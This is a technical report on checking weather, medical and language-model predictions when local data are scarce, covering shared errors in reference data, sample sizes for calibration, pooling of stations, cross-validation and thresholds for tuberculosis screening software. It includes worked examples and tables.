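The three products that Nath and colleagues call independent all use infrared images of the same clouds and gauge readings that countries exchange. The makers of CHIRPS also calibrated its cloud data against a forerunner of IMERG. The three products are therefore probably much more likely to share a mistake than independent products would be.

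Products also change, so a conclusion based on one version may not hold for the next. Nath and colleagues used a version of CHIRPS that its producer, the Climate Hazards Center, plans to retire after 31 December 2026. The center's *CHIRPS* page says that the replacement uses nearly four times as many sources of gauge data. NASA's *IMERG V08 Transition Schedule* says that NASA will recalculate the whole IMERG record, back to 1998, for the next version. A service should record which version it used, and it will need to recheck its scores and any recalibration when a new one is released.

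### Errors shared by the model and the reference

None of these remedies works if the model and the reference have the same errors. Suppose the forecast has a typical error of 4 mm and the satellite product has a typical error of 6 mm. If their errors are unrelated, the mean squared difference between them is 16 + 36 = 52. Subtracting the product's error variance, 36, correctly gives the forecast's error variance, 16.

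Suppose developers trained the model on the satellite product, so that the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.25. Their covariance is 0.25 × 4 × 6 = 6, and the mean squared difference falls to 52 − 2 × 6 = 40. Subtracting 36 now leaves only 4, which implies a typical forecast error of 2 mm, half the true value. An evaluator who made no correction would report an error of √40, or about 6.3 mm, which is also wrong but at least doesn't make the forecast look better than it is.

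Triple collocation fails in a similar way. If the satellite and forecast errors have a covariance of 6, the method overestimates the gauges' error variance by 6 and underestimates the satellite's and the forecast's by 6 each.

| Typical error (mm) | True value | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 2 | 3.2 |
| Satellite | 6 | 5.5 |
| Forecast | 4 | 3.2 |

The forecast now looks as accurate as the gauges, although its true error is twice as large, and the mistake cannot be detected from the three records. For this reason, *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) left out ERA5 when it used triple collocation to assess satellite wind measurements. ERA5 already uses data from weather balloons and operational satellite winds, the two established sources in that comparison, so its estimated error would have shrunk towards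 zero.

Laxmi, an AI rainfall model from Google, raises the same problem for forecasts. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues built it by retraining ECMWF's AIFS to predict IMERG's rainfall instead of ERA5's (*Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, 2026). Measured against IMERG in 2024, Laxmi's one-day forecasts had a CRPS 19% lower than those of the original AIFS. Its ensemble was also much less overconfident, with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.83 compared with 0.50, where 1 is ideal.

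Much of this improvement could be real. Schmitt and colleagues cite evidence that ERA5 produces rain about twice as often in the tropics as several satellite products, and that it underestimates rain from large organised storms there by 25% to 34%. They also note that IMERG has consistently been the best global satellite product in comparisons with radar and gauges. But Laxmi was trained to reproduce IMERG, including its mistakes, and reproducing those mistakes raises its score in this test. WeatherNext 3, also trained on IMERG, improved much less against gauges than against IMERG. Without a similar gauge test, nobody can tell how much of Laxmi's 19% improvement farmers would see in their forecasts.

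In this respect, the African comparison is a better test, because its AI models were trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data, not on the three rainfall products. The products are not fully independent of weather models, though. IMERG uses ERA5's surface temperature and humidity to estimate whether precipitation falls as rain or snow, which hardly matters in most of Africa. CHIRPS uses rainfall from a physical forecast model to divide its five-day totals into days. This matters more, because a forecast could get a good daily score against CHIRPS by making the same timing errors as that model.

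Satellite products have a similar validation problem. The next version of IMERG uses a neural network to estimate rain from microwave readings. *GPROF V08* (2026) describes the network and checks it over the oceans against the same combined radar and microwave product used to train it. The test covers a year outside the training data, and the paper argues that no more accurate reference exists over the oceans. But the test would not reveal a systematic error in the combined product, because the network would have been trained on the same error.

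An evaluator needs at least one source that neither the model nor the reference has used, and more satellite data of the same kind would not provide one. For rain, the independent source is usually gauges outside the international exchange, like most of those in the Western Cape. IMERG also includes a field without the monthly gauge correction, which is better suited than the corrected version to triple collocation with such gauges.

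A weather service could create such a source by sharing most of its gauge readings and withholding those from a few stations for testing. The withheld readings would no longer help correct the satellite products, a real loss in a country with few gauges. The service could reduce this loss by releasing them after the test.

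## How many local observations are enough

A weather service can set aside a few gauges as an independent check, but they may record too few outcomes to be informative. The number needed depends on the question. A few dozen independent cases can expose a badly wrong forecast, but checking the predicted probabilities of rare floods can take thousands.

### The margin of error

Suppose a service collects n independent cases in which the model gave a 30% chance of rain. About 95% of the time, the observed frequency of rain will be within this margin of the true frequency p:

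margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 30%, 50 cases give a margin of about 13 percentage points, so the observed frequency could easily range from 17% to 43%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points. Only days with a forecast near 30% count as cases. If the model gives such a forecast on one day in ten, it takes 500 days to collect 50 cases from a single gauge.

Using more gauges is faster, but one storm can wet them all. If m gauges report on each day and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same day, n readings are worth fewer independent ones:

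effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty gauges reporting on 50 such days supply 1,000 readings. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.16 between readings from the same day, these count as about 250 independent readings, and the margin of error is 6 points instead of 3. Adding gauges soon stops helping, because one day's readings can never count as more than 1/ρ, or about six, independent readings. Another rainy season would therefore narrow the margin more than another hundred gauges under the same storms.

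*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the formula for the margin can fail in small samples or when the frequency is close to 0 or 1. If no flood follows any of 50 forecasts that gave it a 2% chance, the formula puts the frequency at zero with no margin. But if the true frequency were almost 6%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no floods in 50 cases.

Rare events also need greater precision. A margin of 6 percentage points is tolerable for a 30% chance of rain but useless for a 2% chance of a flood. To keep the margin to a fifth of the event's frequency p, a service needs about 96(1 − p)/p cases, which is 224 cases at a frequency of 30% and about 4,700 at 2%. For very rare events, the service must record about 96 occurrences, which would take 480 years for five-year floods on one river.

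### Why small samples make models look miscalibrated

Calibration checks usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. In a small sample, the two will differ by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The usual measures square these gaps or ignore their sign, so the gaps do not cancel out.

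If a perfectly calibrated model makes 50 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only five cases, and the measured miscalibration will average 0.034, equivalent to a typical gap of 18 percentage points. With 1,000 forecasts, the average falls to 0.0017, or about 4 points.

Meteorologists developed a correction for this bias, which *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) traces to two papers from 2012. From each bin's squared gap, it subtracts the part that chance would be expected to produce:

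corrected squared gap = (stated − observed)² − observed × (1 − observed)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of cases in the bin. If it rained after three of five forecasts of 30%, the squared gap between the forecast and observed rates is 0.09, and the correction removes 0.06 of it. Without the correction, a calibration test rejects good models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

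*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects a language model's measured calibration error by repeatedly drawing samples from 771 test sentences. The average error was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The difference is small because the model really was badly calibrated. Chance would account for much more of the measured error in a well-calibrated model.

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. If a model says 30% on some days when it should say 20% and on others when it should say 40%, a single wide bin makes it look perfectly calibrated. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found that an image classifier's calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins but was at least twice that with finer ones. The finer bins relied on 25,000 test images, far more cases than a new weather station can supply.

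### Three tasks with different needs

The table gives the number of independent cases needed for several kinds of check. The first two rows assume a 5% significance test with a 90% chance of detecting the problem.

| Task | Independent cases |
|---|---|
| Detect that rain follows 40% of forecasts of 70% | 26 |
| Detect that rain follows 65% of forecasts of 70% | about 900 |
| Measure a frequency near 30% to within 5 points | about 320 |
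| Do the same in ten districts and two seasons | about 6,500 |
| Measure a frequency near 2% to within a fifth of its value | about 4,700 |

Almost any country that has gauges can realistically detect a gross failure. Certifying calibration for each district is much harder, partly because even a perfectly calibrated model would fail, on average, one of 20 separate checks at the 5% level by chance.

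Fitting a simple correction takes an intermediate number of observations, and a rough fit is often good enough. Each fitted parameter adds roughly p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score on new days, so a logistic recalibration with two parameters and 50 independent cases adds about 0.008. The raw ECMWF ensemble in the West Sahel had a miscalibration of about 0.14, so removing even a tenth of it would outweigh that increase. A correction with few parameters also needs far less data than one that estimates a separate frequency for every bin. Kumar and colleagues show that the binned version needs a number of cases proportional to the number of bins.

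A medical example shows the size of these differences. The ISARIC 4C model estimates the risk that a hospital patient with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Its developers built it with data from UK regions outside London and kept the London data for testing. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) calculated how many patients the London test would need if it were still being planned.

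A standard method shows that 359 patients would be enough to measure how well the model ranks patients by risk to within about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Comparing the total number of deteriorations with the number predicted, to within about 11%, would take 425 patients. Measuring the calibration slope (the b in logistic recalibration) to within 0.15 would take 1,056.

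Deciding whether to use the model would take fewer patients. With 306 patients from London, there would be a 90% chance of choosing correctly between following the model, treating everyone and treating no one, at a treatment threshold of 20% risk. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend 522 patients. Increasing the sample to 1,181 would give 90% assurance of a precise slope, but would add only 8.8% to the study's expected benefit.

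These numbers are low partly because 43% of the patients deteriorated. The standard error of the log of the ratio of observed to expected cases is √((1 − f)/(nf)), where n is the number of patients and f is the frequency of the outcome. If 2% of patients deteriorated, the same precision would require about 15,600 patients instead of 425. The calculations that allow for uncertainty about the model's performance also assume that London resembles the other UK regions. A similar assumption would be harder to defend for a hospital in Chad.

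### Borrowing data from similar places

A new station can supplement its own record with data from similar stations. *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018) tested this with ten days of training data. Each station alone had ten pairs of forecasts and observations to fit four or five parameters. Grouping similar stations raised the average to about 225 pairs and gave clearly better forecasts. With 30 days of data, neither grouping stations nor fitting each one separately was clearly better, so grouping matters most in the first weeks of a record.

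Places with no station must borrow corrections fitted elsewhere. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, tested three ways of fitting EMOS to temperature forecasts in Germany. Lakatos fitted the corrections at 69 stations and held out 30 others. The table shows each method's improvement in CRPS over a neural network that used the same inputs.

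| Data used to fit the correction | Stations with records | Hidden stations |
|---|---|---|
| One station | +14.7% | −4.5% |
| A group of similar stations | +3.3% | −0.2% |
| All stations | +1.4% | +2.5% |

At a hidden station, the one-station method borrowed the correction from the most similar station, which worked poorly because that correction was fitted to the quirks of its own site. For wind speed, the method was 27% better than the network at stations it was fitted to and 27% worse at hidden ones. A service that tested its corrections only where it had gauges would therefore choose the worst method for everywhere else. For temperature, the one-station fit also used 450 days of data, while the regional fit used 30.

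Germany is an easy case, with a training station for about every 5,000 square kilometres, but height still mattered there. One neural network in the test used stations within 50 km regardless of their altitude, and it did badly on the Feldberg, a 1,490-metre mountain. Lakatos also combined pairs of forecasts using weights fitted separately for low, medium and high stations. At the hidden stations, these combined forecasts were 1% to 3% better than those using the same weights everywhere.

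Where stations are sparser, researchers may have to pool whole climate zones, as Nath and colleagues did for Africa. They warn that pooling is least safe where the climate changes sharply over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands and the Rift Valley. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of rain for both a wet slope and a nearby dry valley, but it rains 60% of the time on the slope and 20% of the time in the valley. The pooled frequency is 40%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated and the correction changes nothing, even though the forecast is off by 20 percentage points in both places.

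Similar terrain can be a better guide than a shared climate zone. For rainfall in Switzerland, *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend, 2019) gave more weight to training stations whose surroundings resemble those of the forecast location. This method needs stations in many kinds of terrain, which few African countries have.

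A service does not have to choose between local and pooled data. It can take the weighted average described earlier for short climatologies, in which the regional frequency counts as m extra local cases. The best value of m depends on τ, the typical difference between a place's true frequency and the regional one:

m = p(1 − p)/τ²

Suppose p is about 30% and a new station has 30 independent cases.

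| Typical error in the estimated frequency | Places differ by 5 points | Places differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Local data only | 8.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Regional frequency only | 5.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Weighted average | 4.3 points | 7.7 points |

On a plain, where places differ little, m is 84 and most of the weight goes to the region. In mountains, m is only about 5, and borrowing from the region hardly helps. A service can estimate τ from the differences between its older stations, after allowing for chance variation. The same approach works for the parameters of a correction.

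### Choosing which outcomes to record

Some outcomes are informative enough to be worth seeking out. Suppose a flood model gives a village a chance of flooding above 60% on one day in a hundred. Observers who chose villages and days at random would need about 5,000 visits to find 50 such cases, but they would need only 50 visits if they went when the forecast was that high.

The service must choose which cases to check based on the forecast rather than the outcome. If observers went only where people had reported damage, nearly every forecast they checked would seem to have come true.

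Choosing which cases to inspect can also reduce the number needed to estimate an overall frequency. Suppose a model labels 90% of plants healthy and 10% diseased, but 2% of those labeled healthy and half of those labeled diseased have the disease. Inspecting 200 plants at random gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points for the overall disease rate. Inspecting 143 plants labeled healthy and 57 labeled diseased, then weighting each group by its share of all plants, reduces the margin to 2.4 points. Random inspection would need about twice as many plants to match that.

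The best split depends on error rates that nobody knows in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this problem for language models that grade answers. People first check a pilot sample of about ten answers of each type, use it to estimate the model's error rates, and then decide how to divide the remaining checks across the types. In one example, an equal split needed about 200 checks to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. The adaptive split gave narrower intervals with the same number of checks.

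### Combining a few gauges with many satellite estimates

Prediction-powered inference uses a large set of cheap predictions to improve an estimate from a few measured outcomes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the unmeasured cases) + average of (outcome − λ × prediction) for the measured cases

The second part corrects the bias in the predictions, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average. Choosing λ well makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the measured cases alone.

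Suppose a weather service wants to know how often it rains when the forecast chance is 30%. It has 100 such cases with a gauge and 5,000 with only a satellite estimate. The satellite shows rain in 40% of the 5,000. Among the 100, the gauges recorded rain in 28 and the satellite showed it in 36. Both showed rain in 26 cases, so the satellite missed two wet cases and wrongly reported rain in ten.

| Method | Estimated frequency of rain | Margin |
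|---|---|---|
| Gauges only | 28% | ±8.8 points |
| Satellite only | 40% | ±1.4 points, ignoring bias |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 32% | ±6.7 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.7 | 31% | ±6.0 points |

The satellite data alone would have suggested, with great apparent precision, that the model underestimates the chance of rain. The combined estimate is consistent with good calibration, and with λ = 0.7 it is as precise as an estimate from about 215 gauge readings alone.

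This method also avoids much of the problem of errors shared by the model and the satellite record, because the gauge readings determine the size of the correction. But the gauges must be a random sample of the places being studied. If they are all at airports and the satellite record has different errors in the mountains, the correction will be wrong there.

Even with unlimited satellite data, the share of gauge readings saved is at most the square of the correlation between satellite and gauge. The correlation of 0.74 in the example allows a saving of up to 55%, while a correlation of 0.3 would allow at most 9%. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) notes that the method helps mainly when there are many unmeasured cases and the predictions are fairly accurate. A service can calculate how many gauge readings it needs with the formulas in *Power Analysis for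 Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

### Ranges with a local guarantee

Conformal methods use local outcomes to put a range around each forecast. To get a range that should contain the temperature 90% of the time, a service sorts its n past forecast errors from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 past days, this is the 18th error. If that error was 4°C, tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus 4°C.

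A 90% range will contain tomorrow's temperature at least 90% of the time if the past days and tomorrow are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This guarantee holds for any model, since an inaccurate one gets wider ranges. A 90% range needs at least nine past days, while a 99% range needs at least 99.

The 90% is an average over all the samples a service might have collected. With 19 days, about one service in twenty would get ranges that contain the temperature less than 77% of the time. With 1,000 independent days, the 77% rises to about 88%.

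The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of day separately. If a fifth of days are very wet, ranges that contain the observed value on 95% of ordinary days and 70% of very wet ones still meet the 90% target. A farmer worried about heavy rain needs a guarantee for very wet days, which requires a separate sample of them. The guarantee also does not carry over to a different season, an updated model or a village 300 km away, because the old errors may no longer be typical.

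A related approach issues a warning only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off, which is set using local outcomes. To be 95% sure that at least 90% of warnings at a given cut-off are right, a service needs 29 independent warnings with no false alarms, or 46 with one. It would need more warnings if it tried many cut-offs on the same data.

### Testing at the right distance from the training data

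Most services have too few stations to keep separate sets for fitting and testing, so they use cross-validation, withholding each group of stations in turn and testing the model on it, as Nearing and colleagues did with river gauges. Researchers disagree about how to form the groups.

Random groups make the test easier because held-out stations often have neighbours in the training data. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of the map instead. The choice of test can change the result greatly. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variance, depending on the test.

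Supporters of spatial blocks argue that testing with random groups gives a model good scores for reproducing values from nearby training points. In 2021 Wadoux and colleagues replied that blocks make the model predict much further from its training data than it would in use, which exaggerates its errors. Linnenbrink and colleagues extended that study's simulation, which maps forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. Because the true value was known everywhere, they could compare each method's estimated error with the actual error. They repeated this 100 times for each of four layouts of training points.

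Cross-validation with random groups overestimated the model's performance when the training points were clustered, as weather stations usually are. Cross-validation with spatial blocks underestimated performance in every layout except the one where the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that layout, every form of cross-validation overestimated performance, because no held-out block differed from the training data as much as the new region did.

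Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend testing a model at locations about as far from its training data as the places where it will be used. If villages are typically 150 km from the nearest gauge, the test stations should also be about 150 km from the nearest training station. In the simulation, this method gave reliable estimates for every layout except the new region. The researchers advise against applying a score to places whose conditions differ too much from any in the test.

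Only a random sample of the places where people will use the forecast gives an unbiased estimate of its error. A weather service could, for example, draw 30 villages by lot and give each a rain gauge for a season. The estimate would be less precise than one from hundreds of existing stations, but the sample would include places far from airports and roads. A country with no stations of its own cannot replace such a sample by rearranging data from elsewhere.

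### A new station or a better correction

New stations can also improve the forecasts themselves. ECMWF simulated eight plans for adding stations in poorer countries and the surrounding seas. Its *Impact experiments support initiative for more weather observations* reports that uncertainty fell further as more observations were added, and fell most where the new ones were densest. WMO's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* puts the reduction in forecast uncertainty at more than 30% over Africa and up to 20% in the Pacific. These figures describe uncertainty within the forecasting system, so they do not mean that rainfall forecasts would be 30% more accurate.

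For rain, the gains may be much smaller. In *Sensitivity of precipitation forecasts in tropical Africa to available observations*, Froidevaux (2025) replaced real observations with simulated weather balloons and ran the German ICON model for September 2022. Denser networks typically improved rainfall scores by 1% to 3% in tropical Africa, compared with generally 5% to 10% in Europe, though African scores for heavy rain improved by up to 30%. In Africa, placing balloons less than about 700 km apart added little, probably because the model's simplified treatment of storms had become the main source of error.

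The study covers one month and takes its simulated measurements from ERA5, but a test with real balloons also showed a short-lived benefit. Van der Linden and colleagues examined the effect of about 900 balloons launched from 12 stations in southern West Africa in June and July 2016. The extra data improved the winds at the start of the forecasts, but the benefit disappeared within about a day.

Correcting the forecasts can help more. In the West Sahel, Vogel and colleagues fitted a correction to 20 days of gauge readings, and it cut the Brier score for the next day's rain by 44%. This figure is only roughly comparable to Froidevaux's 1% to 3%, because the scores differ and the raw forecasts were very poor. Most of the gain from correction also comes only once, and improving the forecasts further requires more information about the weather.

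A service also can't use the 700 km spacing to decide how many rain gauges it needs for checking forecasts. Balloons that far apart can track the large waves that organise tropical weather, but rain gauges at that spacing would miss most of the storms between them. A service that already has a few dozen gauges and publishes raw forecasts should probably fit a correction before buying more instruments. A service with no gauges has no local data for fitting a correction, so its first few would be especially valuable.

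## Whether the weather lessons hold for medical AI and language models

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check wherever instruments exist. A rain gauge shows within a day whether a forecast was right. It measures millimetres of water, so any two people who read it will agree. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change whether it rains, although a flood warning can change how much damage a flood does. Medical models and language models often lack at least one of these advantages.

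| | Rain tomorrow | Tuberculosis on an X-ray | An exam question in Swahili | Whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome is available | One day | Until a laboratory test, if anyone orders one | None | Until people rate the answer |
| Source of the outcome | Rain gauge | Sputum test, which misses some cases | Answer key | Raters, who may disagree |
| Effect of the model on the record | None | Its score often decides who gets the test | None | An automated verdict can sway raters who see it |

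### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis software

Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis (TB) have too few radiologists to read chest X-rays. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 or over. The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of TB. If the score is above a chosen threshold, health workers ask the person for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria, often with a rapid molecular test called Xpert. Scores here run from 0 to 100, although some products use 0 to 1.

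The score looks like a percentage but is not the probability that a person has TB. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR. Among those with a test result, 2.5% of people who scored between 40 and 59 had TB, compared with 23.7% of those who scored 90 or more. TB programmes use "calibrating" the software to mean choosing the threshold, not matching probabilities to observed frequencies.

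A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people with TB whom the software flags. But it lowers specificity, the share of people without TB whom it does not flag. The right balance depends partly on how many laboratory tests a programme can afford.

In 2021 WHO published a toolkit for choosing the threshold, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. A programme recruits people like those it plans to screen and gives all of them an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever their score. An online tool then calculates how many cases each possible threshold would find and miss, and what the follow-up tests would cost.

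Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 people with TB, by the earlier formula for the margin of error. Finding them is the expensive part. In a community where 2% of people have TB, the programme would have to test 6,900 people. This would cost about $90,000 at WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, and take nearly three years at a site that can process ten tests a day. In a clinic where 20% of patients with symptoms have TB, the programme would need to test only 690 of them, which would cost about $9,000 and take three and a half months.

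A programme can save money by testing the software on stored X-rays of 138 known TB patients and X-rays of 138 people who tested negative. But patients diagnosed at a clinic are usually sicker than people with undiagnosed TB in the community, so the test would probably overestimate how well the software finds TB in community screening.

### How the best threshold varied

The table shows thresholds from four studies. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) gives the South African figures, and *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives the Vietnamese ones. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes the Manila programme.

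| Product and version | Place | Threshold | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 5 | South Africa | 40 | Best in the study |
| CAD4TB 6 | South Africa | 47 | Best in the study |
| CAD4TB 7 | South Africa | 20 | Best in the study |
| CAD4TB 7 | Manila | 25, then 28, then 32 | Number of people sent for tests |
| INSIGHT CXR 3.1 | Ho Chi Minh City | 22 | 90% sensitivity |
| INSIGHT CXR 3.9 | Ho Chi Minh City | 48 | 90% sensitivity |
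| qXR 3.2 | Uganda | 10 | About 90% sensitivity |

The three versions of CAD4TB ranked people by their risk of TB about equally well, but an update could still more than halve the best threshold. Codlin and colleagues calculated that if a programme updated INSIGHT CXR and kept the old threshold, specificity would fall from 46% to 23%. The programme would run 570 more tests to find 17 more cases, or about 34 tests per extra case, compared with about six per case before the update. Raising the threshold to 48 removed nearly all of the difference.

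The same threshold can also perform very differently from place to place. At a threshold of 50, qXR found an estimated 79% of TB cases in the Ugandan screening. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that, at the same threshold, qXR found only half of the recorded cases among people with advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. TB in people with HIV often causes less visible damage to the lungs.

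The climate relevant to a rain forecast depends on location, but in medicine it also matters which patients a clinic sees, so two clinics on the same street may need different thresholds. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that in South Africa, qXR's specificity at a threshold of 50 was 87% among people who had never had TB but 37% among those who had. Old scars can look like active disease. The review also describes a seven-country comparison in which a shared threshold missed more cases among women and people with HIV and raised more false alarms among men, older people and former TB patients. Performance also varied substantially by country.

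A shared threshold can work. In a five-country study of people with symptoms, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity with one threshold, although the researchers chose that threshold using the same patients. Separate thresholds for each group may add little. Sung and colleagues estimated the risk at each score with a method similar to isotonic regression. A 2% chance of TB corresponded to a score of 53 for men aged 40 or over and 89 for women of that age, but separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A programme with little money should probably start with one good local threshold.

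### One validation or repeated checks

Medical researchers usually ask for external validation, a test on patients from somewhere other than where the model was developed. *From bedside to bench* argues, however, that no tool is ever fully validated, because patients and medical practice keep changing. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for every site to test a model before using it and to keep checking it afterwards. The TB results support repeated testing, since a validation of CAD4TB 6 in South Africa would have given the wrong threshold for version 7 in the same community.

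The main objection is that few poor clinics could spend $90,000 and three years on a study. The software might also change before the study ended. Delay is also harmful, since more than three million people a year develop TB that nobody reports to the health authorities. Carnimeo and colleagues call WHO's method the most scientifically rigorous but say it could be impractical for some programmes.

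Their programme in Manila used a simpler method. Before the software was introduced, radiologists had sent about 35% of people for a sputum test, so the team chose a threshold of 25, which flagged the same share. Two weeks later the share had risen to 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months they raised it to 32, and the share fell below 25%. Over a year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

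This method controls the laboratory's workload, but it doesn't measure how many cases the software misses. The share of screened people who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. The software may have missed some cases at the higher threshold, or the later neighbourhoods may have had less TB. The Stop TB Partnership, which supports TB programmes, lists this stepwise adjustment as one of four strategies. The others range from "set and forget" to the full WHO study.

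A better answer to the objection is to keep an archive of test cases. Codlin and colleagues ran both versions of INSIGHT CXR on the same 2,708 stored X-rays, all with sputum results. A programme that has paid for the laboratory tests once can run each new version on the old images, much as forecasters run a new weather model on past years. Clinics with similar patients could share the archive, and WHO suggests that countries start collecting one before they buy any software. The archive would need new cases as the patients changed, but it would cost far less than a new study for every update. Requiring a full study from every clinic would cost too much, but an archive gives programmes an affordable alternative to relying on a single foreign validation.

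### When testing and treatment change the record

A rain gauge records dry days as well as wet ones, but a TB programme often records outcomes only for people whom the software flagged. In Uganda, 83% of people scored below 10, and the programme did not ask them for sputum. If the researchers had counted only people with test results, a threshold of 10 would have seemed to find every case of TB, because nobody who scored below 10 took the test.

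Sung and colleagues therefore had to assume a rate of TB among the untested, and the results depended heavily on it.

| Assumed rate of TB among people who scored below 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity at a threshold of 50 | 79.1% | 65.6% |
| Estimated sensitivity at a threshold of 10 | 89.9% | 74.5% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points across about 44,000 people means about 88 more missed cases, compared with the 382 that the programme found. The researchers chose 0.1% as their main assumption because another Ugandan study, which tested everyone, supported it.

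A programme could settle the question by testing a random sample of people with low scores. Among 3,000 of them, it would expect to find three cases if the rate was 0.1% and nine if it was 0.3%, which would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. At $13 each, the tests would cost $39,000, which is too much for one clinic but may be affordable for a national programme.

The sputum test is also less reliable than a rain gauge. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people living with TB patients where a single routine test found only 7 of 23 cases. When the software correctly flags someone whom the test misses, researchers count it as a false alarm. The choice of reference can also change which product looks best. In a study of migrants, INSIGHT CXR ranked first against laboratory results, but CAD4TB ranked first against expert readings of the X-rays.

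Treatment can also make an accurate model look wrong, mainly when the model predicts what will happen to a patient. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 hospital patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Doctors respond by treating them, which halves the risk, so only 20 deteriorate and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital recalibrates it to predict 20%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and 40 in every 100 would then deteriorate. The hospital needs to know the risk without the extra treatment, but its records no longer contain that information.

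One remedy is silent validation, in which the hospital runs the model on its own patients without showing staff the results. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as a step between tests on old records and clinical use. It works only until launch, when doctors start acting on the warnings. The hospital could then withhold some warnings at random to estimate what patients' risk would be without them, but that would be hard to justify if the warnings save lives. TB screening largely avoids this problem because treatment usually starts after the sputum test and so can't change its result.

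### Accuracy and confidence by language

Exam questions avoid all of these difficulties, since the answer key exists in advance and the model cannot affect it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, used exam questions to measure how well language models are calibrated in more than 100 languages. They tested eight families of open models on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions. Each question followed eight solved examples in the same language. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose.

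The table shows the calibration error for six of the families on exam questions in 15 languages. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

| Calibration error (percentage points) | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

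In English, seven of the eight families were better calibrated, and all eight were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The gap seems to depend on the training data. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a much smaller gap than Qwen2.5, trained on 29. On the other question set, which covers 122 languages, LLaMA3 also had better Brier scores in languages with more text on the web.

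Well-calibrated models were not always useful. In Yoruba, LLaMA3 had a calibration error of only 8.2 points, its lowest outside English, but it answered just 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its confidence was roughly right but nearly useless, like a forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain every day.

Some of the LLaMA3 figures are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues report that in Chinese the model had a calibration error of 42 points, an accuracy of 23% and almost no discrimination. These figures imply a Brier score of about 0.35 (at least 0.42² for miscalibration plus 0.23 × 0.77 for uncertainty), but they report 0.196. The figures for Aya are consistent, so the general finding probably holds, but the size of LLaMA3's gap is less certain. Most of the tests also used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much less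 capable than the leading models of late 2026, so today's gaps may be quite different.

Tests like this compare a model's performance across languages, not countries. A translated exam has the same questions in Swahili as in English, so a model could do well on it and still answer questions about Kenyan land law poorly. French is an official language in both France and Chad, so a single score for French cannot show whether a model works well in both countries. Measuring that requires questions written in each country.

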